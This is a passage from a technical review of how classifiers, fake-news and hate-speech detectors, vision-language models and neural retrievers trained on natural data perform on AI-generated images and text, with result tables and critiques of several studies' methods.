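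The size of the loss seems to depend on whether a network was trained on other images before CIFAR-10. The seven networks from checkpoints trained specifically for CIFAR-10 lost between 7.4 and 9.1 points. Eight others were first trained on the much larger ImageNet, and all of these except MNASNet lost between 1.8 and 4.3 points. Khan and colleagues instead credit architecture, especially the ability of transformers to relate distant parts of an image. But DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 are convolutional networks from the same family, and the one without ImageNet training lost 8.1 points, compared with 1.9 for the other. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 show the same pattern. The study did not train any single architecture both with and without ImageNet, so its results can't separate the two explanations, but ImageNet training looks like the better one.

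The team also ran the check Borji had proposed by fine-tuning the networks on GenSyn10's training images. All except MNASNet then exceeded 98.5% accuracy on the generated test images, and ConvNeXt-Base reached 99.88%. The images were therefore recognisable, and most of the earlier errors came from the networks' unfamiliarity with generated images.

This check can miss a fault that appears in both the training and test images. HunyuanImage sometimes drew bulls when the prompt asked for bullfrogs. If it did so consistently, a classifier fine-tuned on its images would learn to label bulls as bullfrogs and would still score well on a test set with the same fault. The team found the error by looking at the images, then added scientific names to the prompts and regenerated them.

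Fine-tuning on generated images alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs from 93.66% to 52.02%, although ViT-Base/16 kept all of its accuracy. A company that adapts its classifier to generated uploads in this way could easily lose more accuracy on photographs than it gains on the generated ones.

GenSyn10 is another example of two sources that are easy to separate even though the difference matters little for the task, as discussed in the previous section. When Khan and colleagues trained the same 17 architectures to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from GenSyn10 images, each was right more than 97% of the time. By a standard estimate, only about a quarter of the generated images fell within the region the photographs occupy. Yet most of the classifiers trained on photographs correctly identified the object in more than 90% of the generated images.

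### Why the image results disagree

The figures below are the accuracies of one network on photographs and on each set of generated images.

| Generated test images | Network | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 and Midjourney pictures found online | ResNeXt-101 | 85.4% | about 60% |
| ImageNet-D pool before selection, varied backgrounds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.6% | 95.8% |
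| ImageNet-D after selection | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 21.9% |
| GenSyn10 | Swin-Base | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Selection explains the low score on ImageNet-D but not the 60% in Borji's test, where the number of possible answers probably matters. His networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include parachute, balloon and umbrella as wrong answers for a kite. A CIFAR-10 classifier has only nine wrong answers, and few of them look alike.

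Image content probably matters too. People who post generated pictures online are likely to choose striking ones, whereas the GenSyn10 prompts specified realistic scenes with one clear subject. Odd scenes did not hinder CLIP in the ImageNet-D pool, but CLIP was trained on captioned images from across the web. A network trained only on ImageNet might do worse on odd scenes, such as a bench in a swimming pool.

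There is only weak evidence that better generators explain the rise from 60% in 2022 to 97% in 2026. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is much older than the three generators in GenSyn10, yet CLIP recognised about 95% of its images. Measuring the generator's effect would require repeating one test with old and new generators while keeping the categories, prompts and classifiers the same.

None of these comparisons holds content fixed. GenSyn10 comes closest because its generated images match the photographs in category, image size and number, but its prompts describe invented scenes rather than those in the photographs. If the generated images' sharp focus and single subjects make them easier to classify, GenSyn10 understates the effect of source. A better test would run classifiers trained on photographs on pairs of photographs and their generated counterparts, such as the ImageNet pairs that Odunlami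 and colleagues used for classifiers trained on generated images.

### Fake-news detectors and rewritten true stories

Research on text has come closer to holding content fixed, because a language model can rewrite an article without changing its claims. The main case is the fake-news detector, a classifier that labels an article true or false from its wording alone.

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, started from a collection of true and false articles, mostly celebrity gossip. They gave ChatGPT the title and description of each false article and asked it to fabricate a new one, which produced 4,084 articles. They then fine-tuned ten detectors, built on small language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, on human-written true articles and on both human-written and generated false articles.

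On held-out gossip articles, the detectors caught 98% to nearly 100% of the generated false articles but only 56% to 78% of the human-written ones. To test whether ChatGPT's falsehoods were easy to spot, the team also had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. The detectors wrongly labelled 42% to 76% of these paraphrases as fake. RoBERTa-large misclassified 19% of the human-written true articles and 76% of the paraphrased ones.

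The paraphrases seem to have kept the meaning. Their similarity to the originals averaged 0.95 out of 1 on an automatic measure, and two of the researchers rated a sample about as readable and authentic as the originals. A change in wording therefore seems to have been enough to make this detector label most true stories as fake.

The paper's title suggests that fake-news detectors in general are biased against generated text. But these detectors had trained on false generated articles and no true ones, so they were not examples of natural-to-synthetic use. The result shows the effect of that imbalance, but not how a detector trained only on human-written articles would treat generated ones.

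### Varying the share of generated text in training

Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, answered that question with the same gossip articles. They varied the generated share separately for the true and the false articles in training, then measured accuracy on all four kinds of article. These are some of their results for RoBERTa-large:

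| True articles in training | False articles in training | Human-written true | Generated true | Human-written false | Generated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-written | 83.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| Human-written | Half generated | 80.7% | 19.5% | 75.4% | 99.8% |
| Human-written | Generated | 97.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 99.8% |
| Half generated | Human-written | 75.9% | 97.2% | 79.9% | 20.4% |
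| Half generated | Half generated | 66.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 99.3% |
| Generated | Human-written | 29.0% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 4.4% |
| Generated | Generated | 85.4% | 85.7% | 43.7% | 99.5% |

The top row shows the natural-to-synthetic case, where the detector transfers well. With true and false articles weighted equally, its error rate is 19% on human-written articles and 17% on generated ones. The other nine detectors behave similarly. Averaged over all ten, the error rate is nearly the same on human-written true articles (15.6%) and paraphrased ones (15.7%), which are the most closely matched in content. On false articles, it is 31.5% for human-written text and 25.0% for generated text.

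Transfer in the other direction is much worse. The detector in the bottom row, trained only on generated articles, has an error rate of 7% on generated articles and 35% on human-written ones, mainly because it misses more than half of the false human-written articles. Su, Cardie and Nakov suggest that truth and falsehood may be easier to tell apart in generated articles. This could be because they had ChatGPT paraphrase the true articles but fabricate the false ones from a title and description, and the false ones were shorter. A detector trained on these articles can learn to tell paraphrase from fabrication, or long articles from short ones, which doesn't help it with human writing.

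### How style comes to stand in for falsehood

The rows between these extremes show how the shortcut arises. Suppose a training set contains 100 true articles, all human-written, and 100 false ones, half of them generated. All 50 generated articles are false, so signs of ChatGPT's style always predict "fake" in this set. These signs are easy to learn because ChatGPT's articles differ measurably from human-written ones in punctuation, vocabulary and length, whereas the wording of false articles differs less from that of true ones. Using style reduces the training error, so the detector comes to rely on it.

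The absence of ChatGPT's style also becomes informative. In the example, 50 of the 150 human-written articles are false, so an article without that style has a one in three chance of being false, compared with one in two for the training set as a whole. If all the false articles are generated, that chance drops to zero, and every human-written article in the training set is true.

By this reasoning, as the generated share of the false training articles grows, accuracy should rise on generated falsehoods and human-written true articles, where style points to the correct answer. It should fall on generated true articles and human-written falsehoods, where style points to the wrong one. Su, Cardie and Nakov found these trends in all three of their settings. With human-written true articles in training, accuracy on generated true articles had already dropped from 80% to 22% when a third of the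 false articles were generated. Accuracy on human-written falsehoods held up much longer because the detector still had some to learn from, and it fell to 12% only when none were left in the training set.

A detector can also learn the opposite shortcut. If the true articles in its training data are generated by ChatGPT and the false ones are written by people, it learns to associate ChatGPT's style with truth and misses 96% of generated falsehoods. Someone could therefore get most false stories past it by having ChatGPT write them.

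The detectors learn more than style. One that caught 99.8% of generated falsehoods called about 80% of generated true articles fake, whereas the two rates would be equal if it judged by style alone. Su, Zhuo and colleagues found further signs of the shortcut in a simpler classifier that used a list of measured text features. When they removed the features that differed between human-written and generated false articles, accuracy fell from 96% to 87% on generated falsehoods and rose from 47% to 54% on human-written falsehoods. Accuracy on true articles also fell, so some of the removed features had carried useful information.

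The shortcut fails under the kind of provenance shift described in the previous section, which could arise by accident. For example, a fact-checking organisation might add recent hoaxes, many of them generated, to its training data but take its true articles from an older newspaper archive. This would create the situation in the second row of the table, and the detector would then tend to flag articles from honest newsrooms that use language models to edit them.

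### What to put in the training set

The obvious fix is to add generated true articles to the training data. When Su, Zhuo and colleagues did so, RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose from 24% to 91% on paraphrased true articles and from 78% to 84% on human-written falsehoods. However, a detector trained on equal amounts of all four kinds of article (fifth row of the table) wrongly flags a third of human-written true articles, about twice as many as one trained on human writing alone.

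Su, Cardie and Nakov therefore recommend training on human-written articles alone if the topic will stay the same. If developers include generated text, its share should be lower than they expect in use. For detectors that will be used on new topics, the team recommends adding some generated articles of both kinds, because detectors trained on the mixture generally lost less accuracy when tested on political news.

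A detector that handles generated text well on familiar topics may still fail on human writing about another topic. In that political test, RoBERTa-large trained on human-written gossip fell from 83.7% to 31.4% accuracy on human-written true articles when the topic changed to politics. Rewriting the gossip articles with ChatGPT had lowered its accuracy by only 4 points. Detectors built on two of the other large models, ELECTRA and ALBERT, lost less than 8 points from the change of topic. The political set is also small, with 97 articles of most kinds, and its human-written true articles are unusually long, which may explain part of the drop.

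All of these results come from one generator, the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and mostly from celebrity gossip. The team did not test articles that a person drafted and a language model edited, or the reverse, though they expect these to be more common in practice than purely generated ones. The advice to train on human writing has one advantage as generators change, because a detector trained without generated text can't have learned to depend on a particular model's style.

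### Hate-speech detectors

Hate-speech detectors, which flag abuse aimed at people because of their identity, can transfer well to text from one generator and badly to text from another. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups from six language models. Some came from ordinary prompts and others from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. At least two of three human annotators labelled each text, and they judged 3,641 of the texts hateful.

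The team then ran eight detectors on the texts and scored them with F1, a measure that penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect detector. TweetHate, which was trained on tweets, scored highest at 0.864. Perspective, a Google service, scored 0.821 overall, but 0.878 on texts from GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on texts from GPT-4.

Part of that drop may come from the mix of hateful and harmless texts. About 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful but only 31% of the GPT-4 texts, so a detector prone to false alarms has more chances to make them on GPT-4. But Perspective also did worse on the harmless texts alone, wrongly flagging 18.5% of those from GPT-3.5 and 53.7% of those from GPT-4.

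Shen and colleagues trace much of this to swearing, which appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. Some of the harmless texts used profanity to praise a group. In human-written posts, swearing about an identity group probably often accompanies hatred, so a detector trained on such posts would learn to treat it as a warning sign. This shortcut, learned entirely from natural data, can fail on generated text that contains swearing but no hatred. Jailbreaks may exaggerate the effect, because they tend to produce foul language whatever the subject, and GPT-4 might swear much less in ordinary use.

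Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They confirmed the main findings, but think the original slightly overstated them. The same prompts no longer drew hate speech from some models. GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and the current version of GPT-4 produced none, whereas Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produced 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts. Other jailbreaks might still work on the OpenAI models.

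The new error rates are less certain than the original ones because the language model GPT-5-mini supplied most of the labels. It disagreed with human annotators on 12.4% of a sample of 900 texts, most often by calling a harmless text hateful. On the original texts, it separated hateful from harmless with 86.6% accuracy, the same as TweetHate. Labels of that quality can reveal a large failure, such as Perspective's on GPT-4, but they can't reliably rank detectors that differ by a few points.

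Automated essay scoring also needs trustworthy labels, since a generated essay has no grade until someone marks it. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), trained raters for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, marked essays by several language models without knowing that any were generated. The average scores were between 4 and 5 out of 6. A scoring program that gives such an essay a 5 may therefore be right, and its error is the difference between its score and a blind rater's.

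## Vision-language models describing generated images

Unlike a classifier, which gives each image one label and so can make only one mistake per image, a vision-language model writes sentences, any of which may mention something that isn't in the picture. Such hallucinations are common even with photographs. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into errors about objects, their attributes and the relations between them.

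The main evidence on whether generated images make hallucination worse comes from Gao and colleagues, who tested models from 2023 on photographs and their generated counterparts. The models mostly did worse on the generated images, which the paper calls synthetic image-induced hallucination bias. It is less clear whether the models or the images cause this effect.

### From photograph to generated counterpart

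Gao and colleagues call their method semantics translation because it turns a picture into words and the words back into a picture. GPT-4V captions the picture, GPT-3.5 revises the caption, and Stable Diffusion generates images from it, which are then filtered. GPT-4V's captions mention some objects that aren't there and leave out others, so GPT-3.5 corrects which objects the caption mentions, how many there are and how they relate to each other.

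The team runs the generator many times on the same caption, with a different random seed each time. Among the candidates that pass the segmentation tool's object check, it prefers those with a low DreamSim score and a high CLIP score. DreamSim measures how different two images look, in a way designed to match human judgement, and CLIP measures how well a candidate matches the text annotations.

### What POPE and AMBER measure

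The team converted two standard hallucination tests, POPE and AMBER. POPE asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" about 500 images. It has three versions, each with six questions per image, and the correct answer to half of the questions is yes (*Beyond Attention Imbalance*, 2026). The other half ask about absent objects, which each version chooses differently. The random version uses any absent object, the popular version uses objects that are common in the dataset, and the adversarial version uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a chair if the picture shows a table.

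AMBER has 1,004 images and about 15,200 annotations. Models answer yes-or-no questions about objects' existence, attributes and relations, and also describe each image. Each description gets two scores. CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and Cover is the share of objects in the image that are mentioned.

Suppose a picture contains a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a tree, and a model's caption lists a dog, a frisbee, a tree and a child. One of the four objects in the caption is not in the picture, so CHAIR is 25%. The caption includes three of the four objects in the picture, so Cover is 75%. A caption of only "a dog" would have a perfect CHAIR of 0% but a Cover of 25%, so neither measure is very informative without the other.

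### The results

Each cell below gives the percentage score on photographs, then on generated images. Higher is better for every metric except CHAIR (lower is better).

| Model | POPE accuracy (random) | CHAIR | Cover | AMBER existence accuracy | AMBER attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 70.0 → 66.7 | 14.8 → 17.2 | 59.8 → 49.2 | 82.8 → 60.2 | 58.8 → 57.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 60.2 → 58.9 | 22.1 → 22.2 | 49.9 → 45.3 | 17.0 → 17.2 | 56.1 → 54.8 |
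| LLaVA-v1 | 62.5 → 60.1 | 11.7 → 14.2 | 49.9 → 47.0 | 16.2 → 5.5 | 66.2 → 61.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 90.0 → 84.4 | 7.2 → 12.1 | 50.8 → 43.6 | 72.8 → 70.9 | 73.2 → 67.8 |
| Qwen-VL | 86.1 → 78.4 | 6.8 → 10.0 | 49.3 → 33.8 | 82.5 → 87.4 | 81.8 → 70.1 |

On the random version of POPE, LLaVA-v1.5 fell from 90.00% on photographs to 84.37% on generated images, and Qwen-VL fell from 86.07% to 78.37%. The losses on the popular and adversarial versions were similar. The three weaker models lost less on the random version, partly because their scores on photographs were already closer to the 50% expected from random guessing. mPLUG-Owl, for example, scored only 60% on photographs.

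When LLaVA-v1.5 described photographs, about one in fourteen of the objects it named was absent from the image. For generated images, the figure was about one in eight. Every model also had a lower Cover score on generated images, meaning that it named a smaller share of the objects present. Longer or bolder descriptions alone would not explain the extra errors, because they would also name more of the objects present.

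Qwen-VL's score on AMBER's existence questions is an exception, rising from 82.5% to 87.4%. All of these questions ask about absent objects, so a model that always answered no would score 100%. Gao and colleagues attribute the rise to Qwen-VL's bias against answering yes, since it has the lowest yes-rate of their models on POPE. mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA-v1 score very low because they answer yes to almost every question. Liu and colleagues trace this bias to training sets in which the answer to most questions is yes.

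The paper names attributes as the main source of errors on the yes-or-no questions. They were the most consistent source, since attribute accuracy fell for every model and errors increased on questions about number, action and state. The largest single loss, however, was MiniGPT-4's 22.6 points on existence questions. Results on relation questions were mixed, with Qwen-VL losing 15.7 points and LLaVA-v1 gaining 9.5.

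### Denied objects and the lower yes-rate

Half of POPE's correct answers are yes, so a model's accuracy and its share of yes answers are enough to calculate how often it confirms present objects and how often it accepts absent ones. On the random version, LLaVA-v1.5 confirmed 91.2% of the present objects in photographs but 79.5% in generated images, and it wrongly accepted 11.2% of the absent objects in photographs and 10.8% in generated images. Qwen-VL's confirmations fell from 74.1% in photographs to 59.5% in generated images, while its false acceptances rose only from 2.0% to 2.7%.

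Nearly all of the accuracy these two models lost on POPE therefore came from denying objects that the labels list as present. "Hallucination" usually suggests the opposite error, reporting something that isn't there.

Gao and colleagues conclude that generated images make models under-confident, and so more likely to say no. This is well supported for LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen-VL, whose yes-rates dropped by 6 to 7 points on all three versions of POPE, but it doesn't hold for the other models. The yes-rate of mPLUG-Owl hardly changed. The one exception, a printed value of 53.43% on the popular version, is probably a misprint, since the accuracy and F1 score beside it imply about 96%.

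The printed yes-rates for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-v1 also fell on the random version, but they don't match the accuracy and F1 scores in the same rows. Those scores imply that the yes-rate rose from 59% to about 66% for MiniGPT-4 and from 87% to about 89% for LLaVA-v1. A rise would also fit the results on AMBER's existence questions, where both models accepted more absent objects when the images were generated. Generated images seem to make some models more likely to say yes and others less likely.

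### Position, prompt and temperature

The team also found that hallucinated objects were concentrated near the beginning of descriptions of photographs but spread fairly evenly through descriptions of generated images. They infer that models soon stop making new errors when describing a photograph but continue making them when describing a generated image.

If so, longer descriptions should widen the gap. The team tested this by asking four models for a brief caption and then a detailed one. The gap in CHAIR between generated images and photographs grew from 2.4 to 3.4 points for MiniGPT-4 and from 6.7 to 8.5 for Qwen-VL. It barely changed for LLaVA-v1.5 (3.9 to 4.1) and shrank from 2.8 to 0.4 for mPLUG-Owl.

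Longer responses cause more hallucinations in general, which *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) attributes to the context that builds up as a model writes. It is less certain that they widen the gap between generated images and photographs, especially in relative terms. LLaVA-v1.5's CHAIR score was 2.4 times as high on generated images as on photographs with the brief prompt, but only 1.7 times as high with the detailed one.

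Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. LLaVA-v1.5 also hallucinated more on generated images than on natural ones at every temperature tested. Higher temperatures raised CHAIR for both kinds of image and had little effect on Cover.

### The projector account

Gao and colleagues suspect that the problem arises in the projector, which connects the image encoder to the language model. They argue that the generated image must be recognisable, because a segmentation tool finds the same objects in both images of a pair, and they propose that a later step amplifies differences unrelated to meaning. But their filter partly guarantees that the objects match, because it discards images in which the tool finds different ones.

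They examined two kinds of projector. A Q-former is a small network with a fixed set of learned queries that gather information from the encoder's output. A linear projector multiplies that output by a matrix, and a deeper version stacks several such layers. Liu and colleagues list both as possible causes of hallucination with photographs, the Q-former because it passes on a limited number of tokens and the linear layer because it may be too simple to align pictures with words.

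For each kind of projector, the team compared two versions of a model and measured the distance between the tokens of each photograph and those of its generated counterpart:

| Model | Projector | Language model | Token distance within pairs | Gap in hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-former | Vicuna | larger | larger |
| MiniGPT-4 | no Q-former | LLaMA-2 | smaller | smaller |
| LLaVA | several layers | Vicuna | smaller | 4.35 |
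| LLaVA | one layer | LLaMA-2 | larger | 6.41 |

In both comparisons, the version that kept a pair's tokens closer together also had the smaller gap. The team concludes that the projector causes hallucinations by pushing the tokens of generated images away from those of photographs.

The table also shows the comparison's main weakness, which is that it doesn't isolate the effect of the Q-former. The paper describes turning the Q-former off, but the two versions of MiniGPT-4 are separately trained models with different language models, as are the two versions of LLaVA. Any difference within a pair could come from the language model, its training or the projector.

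The LLaMA-2 version has a smaller gap than the Vicuna version in the MiniGPT-4 comparison but a larger one in the LLaVA comparison. This doesn't fit the simplest form of the objection, that LLaMA-2 handles generated images better than Vicuna. Explaining both results by the language model would require a more complicated effect, such as a language model that works well with one projector but not the other. The projector account remains plausible, but it rests on two comparisons, neither of which changes the projector alone. A clean test would train one model twice with the same encoder, language model and data, changing only the projector.

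The token distances are also inconclusive, because a small distance can mean that the projector has discarded visual detail. If a generated image differs from the photograph in some visible detail, a projector that preserves that detail should keep their tokens further apart than one that discards it.

Differences can also appear before the projector. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Cai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that photographs and generated images already form distinct local groups in the output of an image encoder called Perception Encoder. The paper suggests that the encoder learned the distinction from training captions that identify some images as AI-generated. The models above use other encoders, but the finding shows that a projector can inherit a difference from the encoder.

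Encoders also pass on mistakes. In one example from *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP gave a probability of 82% to a caption that wrongly included a bed. LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder, then reported a bed. If generated images cause more such encoder errors, a better projector would not remove them.

### Did the picture change?

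Some of the apparent hallucinations may accurately describe a generated image that differs from its source photograph, since the labels come from the photograph. *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) explains that describing a picture in words loses information because language can't fully capture exact colours, fine texture, complex spatial relations or subtle expressions.

Wrong labels should be most common for attributes, because the filters check objects more carefully than attributes, and attribute accuracy did fall for every model. A simple calculation shows how many wrong labels it would take to explain the fall. Suppose that a model is as accurate about what it sees in generated images as in photographs, with accuracy a, and that a share e of the copied yes-or-no labels are wrong. Its measured accuracy is then

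a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1).

For LLaVA-v1.5, a is 0.732 and the loss is 0.054, so e = 0.054/0.464, or about 12%. Across the five models in the results table, e ranges from 8% to 18%, with Qwen-VL at about 18%. A 2022 generator working from a short caption could plausibly have an error rate of that size. But the labels are the same for every model, so e should be too. The spread suggests that other causes contribute, although the estimates for the weaker models are rough.

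Changes in the generated images could also explain why models deny that objects are present on POPE. A fork at the edge of a table might be missing from the generated image, or too blurred to recognise, without the segmentation tool detecting the change. Similarly, if the generator adds a cup that the tool fails to detect, a model that correctly mentions the cup gets a worse CHAIR score. Such mentions could appear anywhere in a description, which would fit the even spread of errors.

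Changes in what the pictures show are a less likely explanation for the results on existence questions, where MiniGPT-4 lost 22.6 points and Qwen-VL gained 4.9. To cause MiniGPT-4's loss, the generator would have had to draw a great many of the supposedly absent objects, and Qwen-VL should then have lost points too. The generated images must therefore have affected how the models answer, and in different ways.

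Both causes probably contribute, in unknown proportions. To separate them, human annotators could answer the same questions while looking at the generated images. Their answers would provide correct labels for a second scoring.

### Familiar photographs

The gap might also arise because models do unusually well on photographs they saw in training. POPE draws its photographs from COCO, which developers often use to train vision-language models. *ODE* (Tu, Hu and Sang, 2024) tested this explanation by comparing COCO photographs from POPE, recent photographs from the internet and images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. Models did best on the COCO photographs. They did only slightly worse on the generated images than on the recent photographs.

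This suggests that part of the gap on POPE, perhaps a large part, reflects familiarity with the test photographs. A model might do as badly on a new photograph of the same scene as on a generated image. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the images in the three sets don't show exactly the same things, so the comparison is looser than one with counterpart pairs. But it includes unfamiliar photographs, which Gao and colleagues' experiment lacks.

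There is other evidence that images seen in training distort these tests. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) reports that models often wrongly answer yes when shown counterfactual versions of images from their training data. Most models identified fewer than 70% of the altered images correctly. The best design would generate the counterparts from photographs taken after a model's training ended.

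### Newer models and generators

No one appears to have published a direct replication with models and generators from 2025 or 2026. Several later studies test vision-language models on both natural and generated images, but they use different tasks or lack matched pairs.

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests models' cultural knowledge by showing them a picture of, say, a dish and asking which region it comes from. As a check, for 100 facts, it compared photographs that people had found online with images from two versions of Google's generator. Accuracy was 21.3 points lower on images from Gemini 2.0 Flash than on the photographs, but only 1.7 points lower on images from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

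The facts and questions stayed the same, so the generator version must account for most of that improvement. However, the older version may have drawn the wrong dish or drawn the right one badly, in which case the images caused the errors, not the models. The remaining 1.7 points could be due to a few faulty images, since human checkers judged 5.4% of a separate sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash images to be bad, or to chance, since there were only 100 facts.

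Images from newer generators aren't always easier for vision-language models to interpret. Tu and colleagues also compared images of unusual object combinations from FLUX.1-dev and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. LLaVA-v1.5 answered 94.3% of the existence questions correctly for the Stable Diffusion images and 51.3% for the FLUX images, while MiniGPT-4 scored about 67% on both. The team attributes the differences to how well models understand the various concepts. The two sets of images may have shown different objects, so the figures are weak evidence about the generators themselves.

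In *HaloQuest* (2024), a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations, most models did slightly better on generated images than on real ones. The two sets show different scenes, so the real images may have been harder. Scores on the two kinds of image were almost perfectly correlated across models (r = 0.97), so a model that hallucinates a lot on photographs is likely to do so on generated images too.

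The most recent results show no sign of a large gap, but they are indirect. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs and Gemini-generated images of crowded scenes, where a question might be about one bottle among dozens. The best model scored only 52.8% on matching attributes to the right object in the photographs, so current models can still fail badly at this even on natural images. In a pilot test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had no advantage on images made by Gemini, and another developer's model scored highest.

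*MDMR-Bench* (2026) comes closer to a paired design, although it tests image generators. It gave two of them the same 100 tasks, once with real reference images and once with synthetic ones. With synthetic references, overall scores rose from 87.01 to 87.44 for Nano Banana Pro and from 82.93 to 83.16 for Seedream 5.0. These systems generate new images from the references instead of describing them, so the result is only weak evidence of how a current vision-language model would behave.

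Research has also begun on generated video. *VideoHallu* uses synthetic videos to test whether models understand physics and common sense. It argues that real videos can't show this because they resemble what models saw in training.

### Proposed remedies

Gao and colleagues leave remedies to future work, but based on their explanation of the cause, a deeper linear projector or a model without a Q-former might help. A deeper projector would not be enough on its own, since LLaVA's projector has several layers and the model still had a gap of 4.35.

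Tu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on the generated images on which it had hallucinated, then tested it again on AMBER's photographs. CHAIR fell from 8.1 to 6.5, and the share of descriptions with any hallucination fell from 36.1% to 28.5%. Cover dropped only slightly, from 51.4 to 50.4.

Much of the apparent improvement on yes-or-no questions came from the model answering "no" more often. On attribute questions whose correct answer was "no", its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 90.7%. But the F1 score rose only from 64.8 to 68.0, which implies that the share of its "no" answers that were correct fell from about 90% to 54%. The retest also used only photographs, so it doesn't show whether the model got better at describing generated images.

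A similar approach helps models judge generated images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) tests models with questions about the quality, authenticity and other aspects of these images, and reports that fine-tuning three models on the questions substantially improved their answers. The improvement may not carry over to describing what an image shows, which is a different skill from spotting a generator's flaws. No published remedy appears to have been tested on photographs paired with generated counterparts. A successful remedy would narrow the accuracy gap between the two without lowering accuracy on the photographs.

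## Search systems that rank generated content first

Source bias is a retriever's tendency to rank synthetic items above natural items of equal relevance. Because a retriever orders items by score, even a slight difference in how it scores the two can decide which one people see. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found and named the bias in text search. Later studies found it in image and video search too, though less consistently.

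Most of these retrievers were trained on human-written passages or photographs, so this is another natural-to-synthetic case. Unlike the classifiers and vision-language models in the previous two sections, a biased retriever does not necessarily make more mistakes on synthetic items. It may find relevant synthetic items as reliably as relevant natural ones and still rank the synthetic ones first.

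### Building a mixed text collection

Dai and colleagues used two collections of human-written passages with test queries and relevance labels. SciFact has 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and 300 queries, and NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 questions. The language model Llama 2 rewrote every passage, given only the instruction "Please rewrite the following text". ChatGPT did the same for SciFact only, because the larger collection would have cost too much. The team copied each passage's relevance labels to its rewrite and put both versions into one index, so the retriever ranked them together for every query.

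The rewriting model was not given the queries, so it could not tailor passages to them. It could still have changed the meaning by accident, so the team compared the original and rewritten passages. Most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, when measured with an OpenAI embedding model. At least three people also judged 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. The majority found the two versions equally relevant to the query for all 50 SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs. However, the judges were the researchers and their colleagues, and pairs judged equal could still differ slightly.

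In the third check, the team ran six retrievers on each source separately. On SciFact, some did slightly better on the rewrites and others on the originals. On NQ320K, all six did slightly worse on the rewrites, by 0.8 to 2.8 points for the first result. The rewrites were therefore no easier to find, but this check could not have revealed source bias. If a retriever added the same bonus to every generated passage's score, the ranking could change only when rewrites and originals were ranked together.

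### Relative Δ

The usual score for a ranking is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). It adds up credit for each relevant result, with less credit lower down the list, and divides the total by the best possible total for that query. If only the first result is scored and labels are either "relevant" or "not relevant", NDCG averaged over queries is the share of queries with a relevant result at the top.

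Dai and colleagues score the same mixed ranking twice. The first time, only human-written passages can count as relevant, and the second time, only generated ones can. Relative Δ is the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their mean:

Relative Δ = (human score − generated score) ÷ [½ × (human score + generated score)] × 100%.

A negative Relative Δ means generated passages rank higher. For example, counting only the first result, the neural retriever ANCE scored 15.3 for human-written passages and 24.7 for generated ones on SciFact. The difference is −9.4 and the mean is 20.0, so Relative Δ is −47.0%. ANCE put a relevant human-written passage first for 46 of the 300 queries and a relevant generated one first for 74. The first result was irrelevant for the other 180.

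About 62% of the relevant results that ANCE ranked first were therefore generated. At rank 1, this share equals 50% minus a quarter of Relative Δ, so a value of −100 means 75% were generated, and the minimum value, −200, means all were.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) prints a formula that divides by the sum of the two scores instead of their mean, which would give −9.4/40.0 = −23.5% for ANCE. But its results table gives −47.0, so Xion and Nejdl evidently used the mean, as in Dai and colleagues' definition. They also ran three of the four neural retrievers on the same passages and obtained the same figures as the original study.

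Relative Δ can make a small difference look large when a retriever finds few relevant passages. TF-IDF, an old keyword method, has a Relative Δ of +70.5 on NQ320K, but its two scores, 7.1 and 3.4, differ by less than 4 points.

### The first results

The figures below are values of Relative Δ for the first result.

| Retriever | Type | SciFact, Llama 2 | SciFact, ChatGPT | NQ320K, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
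| TF-IDF | keyword | +25.6 | +30.5 | +70.5 |
| BM25 | keyword | +23.9 | 0.0 | +16.5 |
| ANCE | neural | −47.0 | −31.4 | −26.9 |
| BERM | neural | −37.0 | −32.8 | −51.8 |
| TAS-B | neural | −45.3 | −22.1 | −7.1 |
| Contriever | neural | −25.5 | −31.6 | −22.6 |

All four neural retrievers, which compare embeddings, ranked generated passages higher in all three tests. The gap shrinks when the measure includes more results, because both versions of a relevant passage often appear in the top five. On SciFact, for instance, ANCE's gap shrinks from −47.0 to −14.2 when the measure includes the first five results.

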